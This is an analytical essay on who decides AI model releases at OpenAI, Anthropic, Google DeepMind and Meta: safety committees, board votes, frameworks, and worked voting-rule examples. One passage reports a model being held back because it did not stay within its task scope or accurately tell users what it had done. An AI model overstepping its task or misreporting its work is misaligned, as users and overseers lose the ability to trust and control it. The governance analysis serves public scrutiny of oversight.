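Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In its announcements, OpenAI describes what "we" believe, and it has published no vote counts from either the group or the committee. Not For Private Gain, written around that time, also objected to how the decision was made. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had not updated the framework to specify them. The critics think the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI did slow its training and describe the new controls before the release, so the dispute is mostly about whether a company may write the standard while it is deciding whether a model meets it. The same objection would apply to a board that set its voting threshold after seeing the votes.

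Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and for telling users accurately what it had done. Jain said there was a trade-off, because a model that keeps strictly within its limits may also give up too easily. CBS News does not report who made the decision. The stated reasons did not include any of the three abilities in the Preparedness Framework, so the hold may have come from the framework's review of safeguards or from an ordinary judgement about the product.

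The two decisions are not enough to judge whether OpenAI's threshold is well set. Holding back a slightly improved model costs a company much less than holding back the first model of a new generation, so a company could be strict about the former and lenient about the latter even if the cost ratio for the public is the same.

By November the company had divided its decisions into stages, much like a board that votes again as evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. These judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the committee's oversight. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model before deployment. The word "may" could mean that some stages now skip the group, which would reduce its role, but it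 could equally refer to the many smaller decisions that the 2025 framework never covered.

### A safety board that a partner bypassed

An approval rule works only if the people bound by it wait for approval. In the early years of their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major new uses of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When a former OpenAI employee told the press about this in 2024, Microsoft disputed the account but later conceded it was true.

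Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the board's process at the Musk trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself was a great danger, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need reliable habits by the time its models were more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

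The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the India test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. She also reported that Altman had told them the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. If that account is right, the directors were getting their evidence from the person whose decisions they were meant to check. No voting rule can correct for that, and a board can protect itself only by asking for the records.

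### The vote of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members voted for this: Toner, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair. Four is the smallest absolute majority of six, so any one of the four could have prevented the removal by voting against it.

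Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Sutskever had signed their letter. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote. Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who removed him, only D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

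OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Sam Altman, but he returned because the staff changed the default, which is what would happen if he stayed out. The default was another chief executive when the directors voted, but it became a company with hardly any employees once the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. A group that can make the default worse has the same power as someone who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, even without a vote.

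Altman's removal is less direct evidence about release decisions. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it, and a law firm that later reviewed the removal for OpenAI found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. The former directors put more weight on safety. In depositions for the Musk trial, they said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Halting one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and Kolter's testimony suggests that staff and management accept it more easily. Employees might be less willing to accept a long halt to a product if the value of their shares depended on it.

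### Overlapping boards and part-time members

The Foundation is supposed to control the company, but their boards have nearly the same members. When Not For Private Gain made its case in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The critics add that the committee has only part-time directors, and that they could find no public evidence of staff who help it oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive. Two directors who had joined in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

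The critics' worry about the Foundation's priorities draws on testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The critics accept that the Foundation was never meant to do research, but they think he overlooked the Foundation's duty to supervise.

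OpenAI has replied mostly through appointments and descriptions of its structure. *Our structure* describes all the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent, and says the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His appointment seems to meet a commitment to add, by late October, a second director who serves only the Foundation.

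If the other members haven't changed since 2024, the committee now has five members, three of whom also direct the company. Whether that matters depends on the voting rule, which hasn't been published. If halting a release takes three votes, Kolter and Christiano must persuade at least one of the others, but if it takes two, they can halt it by themselves.

The appointment does less to answer the complaint about time. Christiano remains an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Part-time committees, such as the FDA's advisers, can work well if others gather good evidence for them. But company leadership briefs this committee, so its main source of evidence is the company's own staff.

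Disputes about those staff therefore bear on the committee's votes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks in July, which OpenAI denies, saying the team remains. Three dismissed safety researchers later wrote an open letter to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and they ask for clear rules about what staff may say to outsiders. They have an obvious interest in the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, but their argument about fear does not depend on who was right. A researcher who is unsure whether an objection could get her fired is less likely to report a warning sign, and the committee will not know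 that a warning is missing.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. This could give the committee evidence that does not come through management. The arrangement would be more useful if the evaluators reported directly to the committee and ran their own tests, because four reports based on the same company data would not be independent.

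### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who could consult colleagues and outside experts. If they decided to deploy a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it. The policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these versions show its design but not its current wording.

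The trust that Anthropic described publicly in 2023 has no vote on individual releases. Its trustees hold no shares in the company but choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust can therefore influence release decisions only through the directors it chooses. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The required share rises as the trust gains power, but the 2023 announcement gave no percentages.

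Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. If the override survived the listing unchanged, investors who bought shares on the market may now be part of the supermajority that could weaken the trust. Their influence depends on how many votes their shares carry. A supermajority is harder to assemble from many scattered stockholders than from a few large investors, so the listing could make the trust safer. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI, which reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, to confirm that the committee's rights would continue after a listing.

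Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, once the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The model can become generally available only after the "appropriate" governance body finds the argument adequate. The framework names three possible bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not specify a voting rule for any of them or which one decides in a given case. If their members differ in caution, the choice of council could determine the result.

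Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, leaves release decisions to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The framework does not specify the team's size or how the team settles disagreements.

| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene, or must hear first | Voting rule for releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
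| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2025 commitments | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's committee can halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision | None given |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust hear before deployment | None given |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 framework | Teams that prepare the safety case | One of several councils | None specified | None given |
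| Meta, February 2025 framework | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | None specified | None given |

Meta's Oversight Board has published voting rules, but it has no authority over AI models. A five-member panel hears each case about a post and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus. The panel can publish dissenting opinions, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel. Meta must carry out the decision unless that would break the law, but the board's broader policy advice is not binding. This example shows that a technology company can publish such rules and abide by them, but not that Meta would accept them for a product launch, where an unfavorable decision could cost far more than restoring a deleted post.

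### Writing a voting rule

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out the choices a company would have to make to fill these gaps, including the required majority, the quorum, and whether the board's decisions are binding or only advisory. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding voting requirements favour inaction.

A board's failure to act blocks a release that needs its approval, but lets the release go ahead if the board only has the power to halt it. The two powers are easy to confuse, and Not For Private Gain describes the OpenAI committee's power as an approval right in one place and as the ability to halt releases in another.

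Suppose the example board needs three votes to act, however many members attend, and each member votes according to their signal. The two powers give the same result when all five members are present, but can give different results when some are absent.

| Members voting | Three votes to approve: dangerous systems released | Three votes to approve: safe systems held | Three votes to halt: dangerous systems released | Three votes to halt: safe systems held |
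|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 2.7% |

When two members are absent, a board that can only halt releases lets through two thirds of the dangerous systems, while a board that must approve releases blocks two thirds of the safe ones. Absences could matter more than the choice between a simple majority and a supermajority for part-time directors, who may have to meet at short notice before a launch. Requiring companies to delay release until the committee has met would remove much of the danger.

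When a group's decision is only advisory, the chief executive's influence on the result depends on what he learns. Suppose an advisory group of five considers releasing a dangerous system 20 times as bad as holding a safe one, and recommends release only if at least four of its five signals are clean. The chief executive considers it only 3 times as bad, so he releases when the chance of danger is below 25%. If he sees only a recommendation to hold, he puts the chance of danger at 34% and follows the advice. If he also sees that three of the five signals were clean, he puts the chance at 9.7% and overrules the group. By the group's weighting, the errors over 100 systems are as bad as 50 wrong holds when he sees only the recommendation, and as bad as 78 when he also sees the count.

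A chief executive who is moderately more lenient than his advisers can thus be expected to follow their recommendation if he doesn't know the vote count, though one with a ratio below about 1.9 would release anyway. But withholding the count is hardly practical, because OpenAI's advisory group must give its reasons with its recommendation, and a chief executive who appoints the members can ask them how they voted.
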